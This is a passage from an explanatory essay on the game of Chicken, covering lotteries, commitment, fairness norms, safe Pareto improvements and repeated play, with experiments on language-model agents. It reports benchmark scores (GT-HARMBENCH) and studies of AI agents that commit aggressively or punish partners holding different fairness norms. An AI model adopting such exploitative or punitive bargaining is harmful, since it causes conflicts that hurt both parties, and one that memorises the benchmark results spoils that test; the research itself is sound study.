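If both drivers have radios, they can do better with messages that don't claim the right to cross the bridge first. For example, they can agree to each say "heads" or "tails" at the same moment. If the words match, the driver from the north crosses first, and if they differ, the driver from the south does. Game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery.

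Neither driver can bias the result if the other picks a word at random with equal chances. When the northern driver does this, the southern driver's word matches exactly half the time, whichever word it is, and the same is true with the drivers swapped. Neither therefore has a reason to stop picking at random. Both then follow the result for the same reason they would follow a coin toss they had both watched. Each driver's expected payoff is 4.5 instead of 2.8.

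The drivers must say their words at the same time, because a driver who hears the other's word before speaking can choose the winner. If messages travel one at a time, the drivers can exchange sealed words and open them only after both have arrived. Computer programs can do the same with encryption.

The players also need names for themselves, such as north and south. If they have none, they can each say "heads" or "tails" repeatedly until their words differ. One player is then Heads and the other Tails, and a second lottery decides which of them Dares. Neither name brings an advantage, so neither player gains by trying for a particular one. Farrell's players had the same opportunities to talk and also lacked distinct roles, but they fell short of efficiency because every message in the model was a claim about how its sender would play.

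Heller and Kuzmics (2020), in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, call an equilibrium communication-proof if, after the players have talked, another chance to talk would not let them move together to an equilibrium that makes one better off without making the other worse off. They developed the idea for games with private information, but it applies easily here. The lottery's outcome is communication-proof because the winner would refuse a second draw, even if the loser asked for one. The mixed equilibrium is not communication-proof, because two players who each expect 2.8 would both gain by holding a lottery.

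Julian Jamison, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, is more hopeful than Farrell about talk in general. He gives players unlimited chances to send messages and makes assumptions about which messages they find credible. Under these conditions, meaningful talk leads to a Nash equilibrium, and to an efficient one if the players also talk optimally. In Chicken, though, efficiency does not determine which player should Dare.

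The lottery settles which equilibrium they play only if both players have already agreed to hold it, and agreed on its odds and what a match means. If they used numbers from one to ten instead of heads and tails, they could just as easily run a lottery that one of them wins nine times in ten, and it would be equally hard to bias. In the running game, a player who would otherwise get the mixed equilibrium payoff of 2.8 gains from any lottery that offers more than a 16% chance of winning, because 2 + 5 × 0.16 = 2.8. Both players therefore gain from any split between 16:84 and 84:16, and choosing one is a question of fairness.

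A lottery is also less useful where mutual yielding is valuable. In the variant where each player gets 6 if both yield, the best correlating devices rely on private signals. Two players who hear everything the other says can't create such signals without a go-between.

### What people do with messages

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, had people play a symmetric Battle of the Sexes once with each partner. Some pairs could not communicate. In other pairs, either one player could indicate a planned action before the game, or both could, in one round or three. Messages significantly increased how often pairs played an equilibrium, and one-way messages increased it most. Two-way messages led to more conflict than one-way messages, but one round still solved some of the coordination problem, and three rounds worked better than one. Farrell's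 model predicts this pattern for that game.

People are also fairly honest when they have little reason to lie. Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, ran a Battle of the Sexes in which each player had private information. About 80% of players revealed it truthfully, whether one or both could speak. Payoffs were again higher when only one spoke.

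We can't assume these results carry over to Chicken, because the theory predicts that talk will help in one game and not in the other. A market entry experiment gives some idea of what happens when more people want to Dare than can profit from it. *The Value of Cheap-talk and Costly Signals* reports that players could signal whether they would enter a market whose size changed from trial to trial. They significantly exaggerated their intentions to enter when signals were free, and their signals matched their later decisions more closely when signals cost money. Neither kind of signal had much effect on coordination, and total entry stayed close to the Nash prediction. The game had many players, who saw only the sum of all signals, so two players in Chicken might coordinate better. Still, we would expect similar exaggeration if announcing "I will Dare" is free and might help.

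### Binding oneself first

A threat is easier to believe if the speaker can no longer back down. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the classic treatment of the subject, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a player can gain by visibly giving up options. Suppose the northern driver disables the brakes in full view of the southern driver, and so can no longer wait. The southern driver must now either wait and get 2 or crash, and therefore waits, which gives the northern driver 7.

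Committing not to stop works only if the other driver sees the commitment in time, believes it is irreversible and has not made the same commitment. If both drivers disable their brakes at the same moment, they crash, even though each made the right move against a driver who could still stop.

The choice of whether to commit is itself a game of Chicken. Suppose each player either commits to Daring or waits, without seeing what the other does. If only one commits, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both commit, each gets 0, and if neither does, they play the running game and expect 2.8 each. These payoffs are ranked as in Chicken, so there is again a mixed equilibrium, in which each player commits with probability 4.2/6.2, or about 68%. Being able to commit is valuable to a player who alone has that power, but in this equilibrium each player expects only 2.26, less than the 2.8 they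 would expect if neither could commit. Crashes also rise from 36% to almost 50% of plays.

Commitment can also spoil the lottery. If neither player commits and they hold a fair lottery instead, each expects 4.5. That weakens the temptation to commit, but a player who commits alone still gets 7. In the mixed equilibrium, each player commits with probability 5/9, both commit and crash in 31% of plays, and each expects 3.11 instead of the lottery's 4.5.

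If commitments are visible as soon as they are made, whoever commits first wins. Each player therefore has a reason to commit before the other, which leads to a commitment race. Committing earlier also means knowing less about the other player, including whether they have just made a commitment that is not yet visible. An agent can enter such a race without making an explicit commitment, since training may have fixed its behaviour before the two meet.

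A conditional commitment is safer. A player might commit to follow a fair lottery if the other does the same, and to Dare otherwise. If both commit to the same lottery, each can rely on the other to follow it. But if one insists on even odds and the other on 70:30, neither condition is met and both Dare.

### Language models with something to say

*Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2025) tested talk in Chicken with Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. Both players ran on this model and were instructed to reach a pure equilibrium. In tests covering 16 training runs of 50 games each, they had trouble doing so without messages, and further training on the games did not solve the problem.

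Huh and Mohapatra then varied the number of message rounds, but the players still struggled to coordinate their actions, even though their messages were coherent and generally aimed at an equilibrium. Both were instructed to seek the same kind of outcome, so lack of a shared goal can't explain this. Two copies of one model with the same task may have differed too little to coordinate.

The players converged fully on a pure equilibrium only after Huh and Mohapatra added another language model as a game designer and trained it too. The designer could add statements to both players' instructions or to just one player's, and could change the number of message rounds. By addressing the players separately, a designer can tell one to go and the other to yield, as a traffic light does. With the designer's statements and two rounds of messages, trained players also coordinated with players from separate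 training runs and with untrained players.

Messages did not reliably help in Battle of the Sexes either. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of agents over up to ten rounds. In half of the experiments, each agent sent one message before every round. Without messages, GPT-4o went from almost never coordinating to coordinating moderately often over the rounds. With messages, it improved only slightly and coordinated less overall. Llama 4 Maverick improved modestly without messages and got slightly worse with them, although in Vietnamese its total payoffs were as high or higher with messages. Each setting had only ten runs and the results varied widely, so the differences between languages may be due to chance.

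The largest set of Chicken results comes from *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.1 wrote the benchmark's 1,535 scenarios from a database of AI risks, and 379 of them have the structure of Chicken. Fifteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, each advised both sides of every scenario without seeing the advice given to the other side.

| Model | Both yield | One Dares, one Yields | Crash or unusable answer |
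|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| Average of all 15 | 77% | 13% | 10% |

The preference for yielding does not seem to depend on the stories. When Cobben and colleagues showed only the payoffs, without the stories, the average score rose by 2 percentage points in Chicken and fell by 47 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

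Cobben and colleagues count an outcome as a success if it gives the highest total payoff. In 61% of the Chicken scenarios, only mutual yielding does so, and in another 33% it ties with the outcomes in which only one side yields. The score therefore mostly measures how often both sides yield, even though mutual yielding is not an equilibrium. The score also depends heavily on the exact payoffs GPT-5.1 chose. When Cobben and colleagues redrew the payoffs at random but kept their order, the outcome with the highest total changed in 67% of draws. In the running game, two models that both yield would fail by this measure, because they earn a total of 8 instead of 9.

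A model can therefore score high and still be easy to exploit. When different models advised the two sides, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 8 points lower in Chicken than when it advised both, and Qwen3 8B scored 19 points higher. A model that nearly always Yields seldom crashes, whoever its partner is, but a partner that Dares gets the larger payoff.

Cobben and colleagues also tested five interventions on six models by adding a few sentences to each scenario. A mediator worked best, raising the share of best outcomes across all six types of game by 31 percentage points from a baseline of 62%. Their general description of the mediator resembles a correlated equilibrium, in which a known random device gives each player a private recommendation. But the text added to the scenarios doesn't mention such a device. It states that a respected mediator recommends a certain action, which in Chicken is normally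 Yield for both players. Always telling both players to yield violates the obedience conditions, so the result shows that the models take advice but doesn't show that the advice is self-enforcing.

Messages and contracts increased crashes in Chicken, from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts. In the message condition, each model read that the other side had said it would Yield. In the contract condition, it read that a binding agreement with heavy penalties committed the other side to Yielding. Daring is the best reply to an opponent who will certainly Yield, so the models that Dared reasoned correctly from what they had read. They crashed because both sides received the same false assurance. The models could not talk or make binding commitments themselves, so the experiment provides little evidence about how they would use a real radio or a real contract.

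Two of the other interventions change the incentives. One threatens a model with penalties for not yielding, and the other offers it a payment from its opponent for yielding. In the running game, a fine of more than 3 for Daring would make yielding the better choice whatever the other player did, so both players would yield and get 4.

Somebody still has to decide which outcome to recommend or enforce. Cobben and colleagues chose the one with the highest product of the two players' gains, measured from each player's lowest possible payoff. In the running game this rule gives mutual yielding, because 4 × 4 = 16 is more than 7 × 2 = 14, although the total payoff is higher when only one player Dares. If a fair lottery over who Dares is also an option, the rule gives the lottery instead, because its product is 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25.

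## Which norm would negotiators agree on, and what if they bring different ones?

In the running game, even odds are an obvious compromise for negotiators who accept a lottery. The unequal game has no obvious compromise. Winning is worth 10 to the row player and 7 to the column player, so even odds give them averages of 6 and 4.5. The column player can complain of getting less, and the row player can reply that the total would be higher if the row player won more often.

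Let *s* be the row player's share of the wins, either the probability of winning a single lottery or the proportion of rounds won over many meetings. The row player's average payoff is 2 + 8*s* and the column player's is 7 − 5*s*. Every share from 0 to 1 is Pareto-efficient and, like the fair coin, self-enforcing, so the players need another principle to choose *s*.

One such principle is a welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes for the players jointly. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, list four that economists often discuss. Three of them measure each player's gain from a disagreement point, the payoffs that the players would supposedly receive if they reached no agreement. If no agreement means a crash, the disagreement point is (0, 0), and the rules give these results in the unequal game:

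| Rule | What it selects | Row player's share of wins | Average payoffs (row, column) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | the highest total | 1 | 10, 2 |
| Nash | the highest product of the two gains | 0.58 | 6.60, 4.13 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | the same fraction of each player's largest possible gain | 0.53 | 6.23, 4.36 |
| Egalitarian | the highest gain for whoever gains less | 0.38 | 5.08, 5.08 |

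The total payoff, 9 + 3*s*, is highest at *s* = 1. The Nash product, (2 + 8*s*)(7 − 5*s*), is highest at *s* = 46/80. The Kalai-Smorodinsky share makes (2 + 8*s*)/10 equal to (7 − 5*s*)/7, and the egalitarian share makes 2 + 8*s* equal to 7 − 5*s*.

### The case for each rule

The utilitarian rule is most attractive to people who do not yet know their roles. Someone equally likely to be the row player or the column player would average 6 under it, compared with 5.36 under the Nash rule, 5.29 under Kalai-Smorodinsky and 5.08 under the egalitarian rule. But someone who already knows they are the column player can expect only 2, which they could get without negotiating by yielding every time.

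The utilitarian rule also assumes that we can compare one player's units with the other's. Doubling all the column player's payoffs would not change which outcomes or gambles that player prefers, but the total would then be highest if the column player always won. The egalitarian rule has the same weakness. Doubling the row player's payoffs would cut the row player's egalitarian share from 0.38 to 0.14. If the units are comparable, for instance because both players care only about the same kind of money, the egalitarian rule has the advantage that neither player can complain of gaining less than the other.

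The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky shares stay the same however we rescale either player's payoffs. At the Nash share, a small shift in the odds lowers one player's gain by the same percentage as it raises the other's. At the Kalai-Smorodinsky share, each player gets about 62% of the most they could have hoped for.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule depends on each player's largest possible gain, so it is sensitive to outcomes that nobody was going to choose. If the negotiators rule out any share above 3/4 for the row player, that player's largest possible gain falls from 10 to 8. The Kalai-Smorodinsky share then falls from 0.53 to 0.44, while the Nash share stays at 0.58.

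Under the Nash rule, raising the row player's prize from 7 to 10 lowers the column player's average from 4.5 to 4.13. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also lowers it, to 4.36, although Stastny and colleagues credit that rule with avoiding such losses, on the principle that higher payoffs should never make anyone worse off. The rule ensures only that better prospects for the row player never hurt the row player. Of the four rules, only the egalitarian one lets both players gain from the larger prize.

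### Where to measure from

Negotiators who agree on a formula can still differ on the disagreement point. Either player can guarantee a payoff of 2 by yielding, so a negotiator might measure gains from (2, 2) instead of from a crash. The row player's gain is then 8*s* and the column player's is 5(1 − *s*). The Nash product becomes 40*s*(1 − *s*), which is highest at *s* = 1/2, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky share is also 1/2. The other two rules give the same shares as before, because subtracting 2 from both players' payoffs doesn't change which share maximizes the total or which one equalizes the gains.

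The row player does worse after this change because a losing player still receives 2. When payoffs are measured from zero, that 2 is a larger share of what the column player can get than of what the row player can get. Losing therefore reduces the column player's payoff by a smaller proportion, and under the Nash rule the column player loses more often. When payoffs are measured from 2, a loser gains nothing in either role, so this difference disappears.

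Neither point is clearly right. A crash happens if both players carry out a threat to Dare, but a player who expects the other to Dare does better to yield. A payoff of 2 is the least a careful player need accept, but no pair of actions gives both players 2. A third candidate is the mixed equilibrium, which is worth 2.5 to the row player and 2.8 to the column player. Starting from that point, the Nash share is only 0.45. Two players who both endorse Nash's formula could therefore propose different shares, 0.58 and 0.45, each with a respectable argument.

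In 1955 the philosopher Richard Braithwaite made an early attempt to settle a dispute of this sort, between a pianist and a jazz trumpeter who lived within earshot of each other and both wanted to play at the same hour. He gave the trumpeter 26 evenings for every 17 of the pianist's, essentially because the trumpeter minded less if both played at once and so had the stronger threat. John Rawls later objected that a threat advantage is no basis for fairness. The same objection applies to using a crash as the baseline for measuring gains.

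### Agents trained on different norms

Stastny and colleagues consider two companies that train agents separately, each with a defensible idea of fairness, and deploy them without consulting each other. They call a game a bargaining problem if it has several Pareto-optimal equilibria and the players prefer different ones. A bargaining problem is symmetric if, for every attainable pair of payoffs (*a*, *b*), the pair (*b*, *a*) is also attainable.

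They argue that a fair coin is the natural solution in symmetric problems because every impartial welfare function selects it (impartial meaning that it makes no difference which player is which). This is slightly too strong. In the running game, every lottery between the two wins has a total payoff of 9, so the utilitarian rule permits the fair coin without singling it out. Still, nobody has an impartial reason to reject it. In asymmetric problems, impartial rules select different outcomes, and agents that follow different rules may clash, which is called normative disagreement.

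In simplified notation, their formal definition of a norm for two players is a list

*N* = (*C*₁, *C*₂, *d*₁, *d*₂, *P*₁, *P*₂).

Player 1 complies with the norm by following a policy in the set *C*₁ and punishes a departure from it by following one in the set *P*₁. The test *d*₁ takes everything player 1 has observed so far and returns "true" if there has been a departure that calls for punishment. Player 1's policy is compatible with the norm if it follows a policy from *P*₁ whenever the test returns "true" and one from *C*₁ otherwise. The other three entries do the same for player 2. In the unequal game, one norm might have the row player always Dare and the column player always Yield. Another might have them take turns, with each player Daring for a while after the other Dares out of turn.

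The experiments used four games, none of them Chicken. Two of them, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have a single cooperative outcome that everyone can recognise. In the Coin Game, two players on a grid each gain 1 for any coin they pick up and lose 2 when the other takes a coin of their colour. The other two games are asymmetric bargaining problems. One is a repeated Battle of the Sexes in which the players get (4, 1) if they meet at one event, (2, 2) if they meet at the other, and nothing if they miss each other. The utilitarian rule selects the first meeting, the egalitarian rule selects the second, and the Nash rule gives each an equal chance. The other is a coin game in which the players can collect some coins only by stepping on them together, which benefits one player more. The player who benefits less can also take certain coins alone, which lowers the combined payoff.

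Some of the agents learned with LOLA, an algorithm that takes the other agent's learning into account. The rest used a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT. An amTFT agent first learns a cooperative policy that maximises a given welfare function, along with a policy for punishing the other player. It then cooperates until it detects the other player departing from the cooperative policy, and punishes for a time. Stastny and colleagues gave some of these agents a utilitarian welfare function and others an inequity-averse one, which subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards.

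They then compared self-play, in which agents meet the partners they trained with, with cross-play, in which they meet agents from separate training runs. The scoring was generous because a pair scored 1 if its outcome was the best possible by either welfare function. A pair scored 0 if it did no better than a complete failure to cooperate.

In the two games with a single cooperative outcome, agents typically cooperated in cross-play too. In the bargaining problems, scores fell a little when agents with the same welfare function met, and steeply when their welfare functions differed. The evidence is better for amTFT than for LOLA. LOLA has no explicit welfare function, so the experimenters had to sort its agents by the outcomes they reached. In the bargaining coin game, nearly all reached egalitarian outcomes.

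When amTFT agents with different norms played Battle of the Sexes, they did not treat each other's norms as defection and kept failing to coordinate. In the coin game, they mistook the difference for defection and punished partners that were only following another norm of fairness.

### Agents that can change norms

To fix both faults, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a set *W* of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. An agent running this version, amTFT(*W*), starts with one of these functions. If it detects that the other agent is cooperating by a different welfare function, it draws again from *W*. It punishes only if the other agent's behaviour can't be explained this way. The researchers call such a policy norm-adaptive. If two agents accept the same two functions and are equally likely to draw either, each round of draws has a one-half chance of matching, so they need two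 rounds on average.

The table gives the cross-play scores in the bargaining coin game. The two agents have different roles in the game, so the scores depend on which agent holds which norm.

| First agent accepts | Second agent: utilitarian only | Second agent: inequity-averse only | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
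| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When each agent had a single norm and the two norms differed, the pair scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 in the other. A plausible explanation is that different norms do little harm if each agent holds the one that favours its partner. In the arrangement that scored 0.12, making one agent flexible raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was.

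In Battle of the Sexes, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets of acceptable welfare functions had none in common. Redrawing can't help then, because an agent that accepts only the utilitarian rule will never match one that accepts only the egalitarian rule. The method also required each agent to know the other's rewards exactly, and designers to write a short list of welfare functions in advance. Companies that don't consult each other might well write different lists.

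### What flexibility costs

An agent that accepts either norm will end up following the inequity-averse one whenever it meets a partner that accepts nothing else. Its designers may regret having made it flexible. In the unequal game, suppose the row player's designers prefer the utilitarian rule and the column player's prefer the egalitarian one, and each side can build an agent that accepts only its favourite or one that accepts both. If we ignore the rounds before the agents match, and assume that two inflexible agents crash, the designers face these payoffs:

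| | Column's agent insists | Column's agent is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Row's agent insists** | 0, 0 | 10, 2 |
| **Row's agent is flexible** | 5.08, 5.08 | 7.54, 3.54 |

Designers' choice of which norms to give their agents is itself a game of Chicken, like the drivers' choice of whether to commit to Daring. Norm-adaptive agents therefore move the problem from the drivers to the designers, who may have more time to talk.

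Stastny and colleagues also prove a limit on how well inflexible agents can do. Suppose two norms each prescribe an equilibrium, and each player follows a different one. Each player can earn at most the lower of their own payoffs under the two norms. Otherwise a player could gain by abandoning one of the norms while the other player kept to it, and that norm would not be an equilibrium. In the unequal game, a utilitarian row player can therefore get at most 5.08 against an egalitarian column player, who can get at most 2. A policy that does better than this against a variety of partners cannot be in equilibrium with all of them, so some partner can exploit it.

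When norms clash in practice, payoffs may fall well below the limit. In Chicken the harshest punishment is to Dare, which holds the other player's payoff to at most 2. If two agents each see the other's norm as an offence and punish it indefinitely, they crash in every round.

### People disagree in the same way

Romero and Zhang (2018), in *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games*, found a similar pattern in people. They had 144 students play Battle of the Sexes, with each pair playing between 67 and 142 rounds. Meeting at the column player's favourite place always paid that player 10, and meeting at the row player's favourite paid the row player between 10 and 50. In both cases the other player got nothing. If they failed to meet, both lost 1.

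When the prizes were unequal, only 46% of pairs settled on a pattern that matched one of three rules. In 23% of pairs, the players took strict turns, which gives each the same number of wins and matches the Nash rule measured from a loser's payoff. In 18%, the column player got enough extra wins to equalise earnings, which matches the egalitarian rule. In 5%, the pair always played the row player's favourite, which maximises the total and matches the utilitarian rule. Another 5% always played the column player's favourite, which has the lowest total of any efficient pattern, so the pairs that reached the utilitarian outcome may not have been aiming for it.

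Unequal prizes also made agreement harder from the start. Well over half of the pairs whose first game had equal prizes settled on a shared principle, but no more than a third did when the first game had prizes of 50 and 10. Players tended to favour the principle that suited their role, which was taking turns for row players and equal earnings for column players. In one pair with prizes of 20 and 10, each player insisted on their own principle to the end and averaged 4.5 per round. Equal earnings would have given each of them 6.7, and taking turns would have given them 10 and 5, so even the player who objected to turns would have gained by accepting them.

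Experience also affected which norms students used. Two groups from the same university acquired somewhat different norms within an hour by playing the same games in a different order. The group that began with equal prizes took turns in 34% of its unequal games, compared with 12% for the group that began with the most unequal prizes. The second group equalised earnings more often, in 22% of games compared with 14%.

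### Refusing some of the time

When negotiators disagree about what is fair, one option is to tolerate other people's ideas of fairness while making sure that nobody profits from an unfair demand. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also gets less than it would have from the fair one. In his example, you consider payoffs of (12, 12) fair, the other player considers (11, 13) fair, and you each get 8 if you fail to agree. Settling for (11, 13) would reward the other player for a skewed idea of fairness. You could instead settle for (10, 11), which gives the other player less than the 12 available by agreeing with you but still gives you both more than 8.

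Yudkowsky later put the idea in terms of probability, which suits Chicken better. Suppose you think the fair lottery in the running game is right, which gives each player an average of 4.5, but the other player always Dares. If you yield with probability *q* and otherwise Dare, the other player averages 7*q*, which is less than 4.5 when *q* is below 4.5/7, or about 0.643. Yielding with a probability just under that threshold therefore makes always Daring slightly less profitable for the other player than the fair lottery.

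Smaller demands take fewer refusals to make them unprofitable. A player who insists on winning 55% of the time would average 4.75, so refusing about 5% of the time is enough to remove the gain. In the unequal game, suppose the row player proposes the Nash share measured from a crash, which gives that player 6.60, while the column player thinks gains should be measured from 2, which makes 6 the row player's fair payoff. The column player then needs to refuse only 9% of the time. If a utilitarian row player demanded every win from an egalitarian column player, the column player would refuse 49% of the time, causing a crash each time.

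The policy lowers a player's payoff when it fails to change the other player's mind. In the running game, someone who yields 64.3% of the time to a constant Darer averages 1.29, compared with 2 for always yielding, and the two crash in 36% of rounds, about as often as in the mixed equilibrium. Refusal is not a best reply in any single round, so like any commitment it helps only if the other player learns of it in time and believes it. That might happen between players who meet repeatedly or programs that can read each other's code, but not between two strangers who meet once at a bridge.

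The policy also presupposes an answer to the question the four rules left open. Yudkowsky acknowledges this and assumes that each player has some "magical" way of identifying the fair outcome. *Cooperative Oracles*, which formalises the proposal, likewise takes as given a set of outcomes in which each player does not feel exploited.

Some of the waste may be avoidable. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong proposed that each player should get whatever the other thinks is fair for them. In the example above, this gives (11, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11). For a utilitarian row player and an egalitarian column player in the unequal game, it gives 5.08 and 2, the upper limit that Stastny and colleagues derived for players who follow different norms. But a player's payoff then no longer depends on their own demand. The second player gets 12 whether they claim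 12 or 13, so nothing deters them from overclaiming at the first player's expense. A small penalty for each step away from fairness restores the deterrent. The penalty has to be larger when the players trust each other less.

### Making failure less costly

The other reply is to leave the dispute about fairness unresolved and try to replace the crash with a milder outcome. Later work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, where several of Stastny's co-authors were based, has mostly taken this approach.

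A fair lottery may also fail because players may disagree about what would happen without an agreement, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. If each expects to Dare while the other Yields, both expect 7 in the running game, and neither sees a coin toss worth 4.5 as an improvement. A player may also pretend to expect this. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the game that leaves every player at least as well off however they would have played the original, so players can accept it without agreeing on a forecast or on who should win.

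*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with a story about two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to a commission, which can send an army to demand the desert or use the army only for defence and give the desert up. If both demand it, they go to war and each gets −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. These payoffs are ordered as in Chicken. A commission could also send its leader without an army, but having an army is always better, so the commissions would normally ignore that option.

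Suppose the two governments tell their commissions to send no armies, and to treat a clash between the two unarmed leaders as if it gave each country −3. The commissions face a game with the same structure as before. If both would have demanded the desert with armies, both now demand it with leaders, and each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. In every other case, the countries get what they would have got with armies.

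The argument assumes that the commissions ignore any action that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each government's instruction must also apply only if the other government gives the matching one, since an unarmed leader would be helpless against an army. Both sides must therefore be able to see the instructions, and the instructions must bind the commissions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores a less demanding arrangement, in which the other side can detect a broken promise only afterwards.

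Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that most earlier kinds of safe improvement fail in plain Chicken because it has no spare action to play the part of the unarmed leader. Their first remedy is to let the players pay each other. Their theorem shows that this works in the unequal game but not in the running game. In the running game, the two outcomes where one player wins already have the highest total payoff, 9, so neither player can improve on them without the other losing. The row player's payoffs in those outcomes, 7 and 2, must therefore stay fixed. The new game must also preserve the relative sizes of all the differences between payoffs, so the rest must stay fixed too.

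In the unequal game, only the row player's win reaches the highest total, 12, so there is some room to improve the other outcomes. The best scheme raises the row player's payoffs from 0, 2, 4 and 10 to 3.75, 5, 6.25 and 10, and leaves the column player's unchanged. The players agree beforehand which real moves and payments will follow from each combination of symbolic choices. For example, if the column player wins the symbolic game, the row player still Dares in the real one and gets 10, then pays the column player 5, leaving the row player with 5 and the column player with 7. The row player gets the whole benefit, so the column player has no particular reason to accept or refuse the scheme.

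An outside investor can help in both games. In the running game, the players again choose symbolically but always carry out a real outcome whose payoffs total 9. They divide those payoffs so that each gets what their symbolic choices would have earned, and pay the investor the remainder, which is 9 after a symbolic crash and 1 if both symbolically yield. An investor who expects the mixed equilibrium would pay up to 0.36 × 9 + 0.16 × 1 = 3.4 for this right. The players split the price, so each expects 2.8 from the game plus 1.7 from the investor, or 4.5, as much as from a fair coin. This works only if the players can transfer payoffs without loss, the investor has no influence on their choices, and the players don't learn the price until they have played, since knowing it might change what they expect of each other.

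### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, avoid the need for payments by assuming that players are computer programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default strategy. If the two defaults would lead to an inefficient outcome, each program produces a set of replacement outcomes it would accept, and this set may depend on the other program's set. The programs then play an efficient outcome that is in both sets, or revert to their defaults if the sets don't overlap.

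Even though each side can propose replacements that favour itself, some replacements are safe to offer. Suppose the defaults would lead to a crash in the running game. The row player's program can accept every outcome from (2, 2) to (7, 2), since none gives the column player more than 2, and the column player's program can likewise accept every outcome from (2, 2) to (2, 7). The only outcome both accept is (2, 2), and each program keeps its chance of a 7 against a more accommodating partner.

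DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player does at least as well in expectation by offering such a set. Each player is then guaranteed at least the lowest payoff they get in any efficient outcome. This guarantee is modest, because in both the running game and the unequal game that payoff is 2, which is also what a player gets by always yielding. No single cell gives (2, 2), so the programs would have to reach it with a lottery, for example by both yielding half of the time and crashing the other half.

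The most important assumption is that one player's willingness to renegotiate won't make the other bargain harder. If both players keep playing the original mixed equilibrium but each get 2 instead of 0 whenever they would have crashed, their average payoff rises from 2.8 to 3.52. But a player who expects to get 2 after a crash does as well by Daring as by yielding against a Darer, and gets 3 more by Daring against a yielder. If both therefore Dare every time, each gets 2, which is less than the 2.8 they averaged when a crash gave them 0.

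The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges this danger in a research agenda from April 2026. It considers requiring an agent to make the same demands it would have made if the other agent had refused to take part in the scheme. To check this, the other agent has to verify how the first would have behaved in a situation that never arose. The Center also concedes that the 2024 algorithm needs reworking, because it offers its fallback unconditionally and so can be exploited. The Center's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that readable code can also make a commitment to an aggressive demand more credible and therefore more tempting.

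## What do simple learners settle on when they play repeatedly?

Two drivers who commute in opposite directions over the single-lane bridge meet there every morning. They cannot read each other's code or sign an agreement, but each remembers what the other did yesterday and will face the same choice tomorrow, so they can learn and can follow patterns that strangers cannot. Most of the learning rules below reduce crashes, but often by having the same driver wait every day.

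### What repetition permits

The drivers could take turns. In the running example, this gives each an average of 4.5, the same as deciding by a fair coin flip. Nobody has to enforce the arrangement, because the drivers play one of the two pure equilibria in every round.

Going first is still slightly better for impatient players. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. With δ = 0.9, the driver who Dares first averages (7 + 2 × 0.9)/1.9 = 4.63, and the other averages 4.37. To decide who goes first, the drivers could choose at random each round until exactly one of them Dares, then alternate from there. If each Dares with probability 3/5, the random phase lasts about two rounds on average.

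In the variant where both yielding pays 6, taking turns is wasteful and the drivers would rather both yield every day. This does need enforcement, since either could get 7 by Daring. Suppose that after one driver Dares, the other Dares in every later round. The offender can then do no better than yield and get 2. Keeping to the arrangement is worth 6 + 6δ + 6δ² + …, or 6/(1 − δ), and breaking it is worth 7 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives the condition

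6 ≥ 7(1 − δ) + 2δ, hence δ ≥ 1/5.

Even rather impatient drivers meet this condition. The threat is also easy to believe, because the punishing driver gets 7 a round, more than before. But if the drivers disagree about who Dared first, each claims the right to punish and they crash. By the same calculation, δ must be at least 3/5 in the running game to sustain an outcome that yields less than taking turns.

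These arrangements still work when the drivers know which day is the last. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma they would fail, because the last round has only one equilibrium, so nobody can promise a reward or threaten a penalty in it. In the variant, the drivers can both yield for a while and then take turns on the last two days, which gives each driver 7 + 2 = 9 over those days. A driver who has Dared too early gets 2 + 2 = 4 over those days, and so loses 5 after gaining only 1.

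Repetition also allows unfair equilibria, such as one driver yielding every day or two days in three. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any average payoffs above what each can guarantee alone. The drivers therefore have more equilibria to choose from than in a single meeting.

### How people discover turns

In *How Individuals Learn to Take Turns*, Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues conjecture that players who cooperate will alternate if the two unequal payoffs add up to more than twice the equal payoff, and will otherwise choose the same action at the same time. By this rule, players should alternate in the running game, where the unequal payoffs total 9 and twice the equal payoff is 8, and both yield in the variant, where the totals are 9 and 12.

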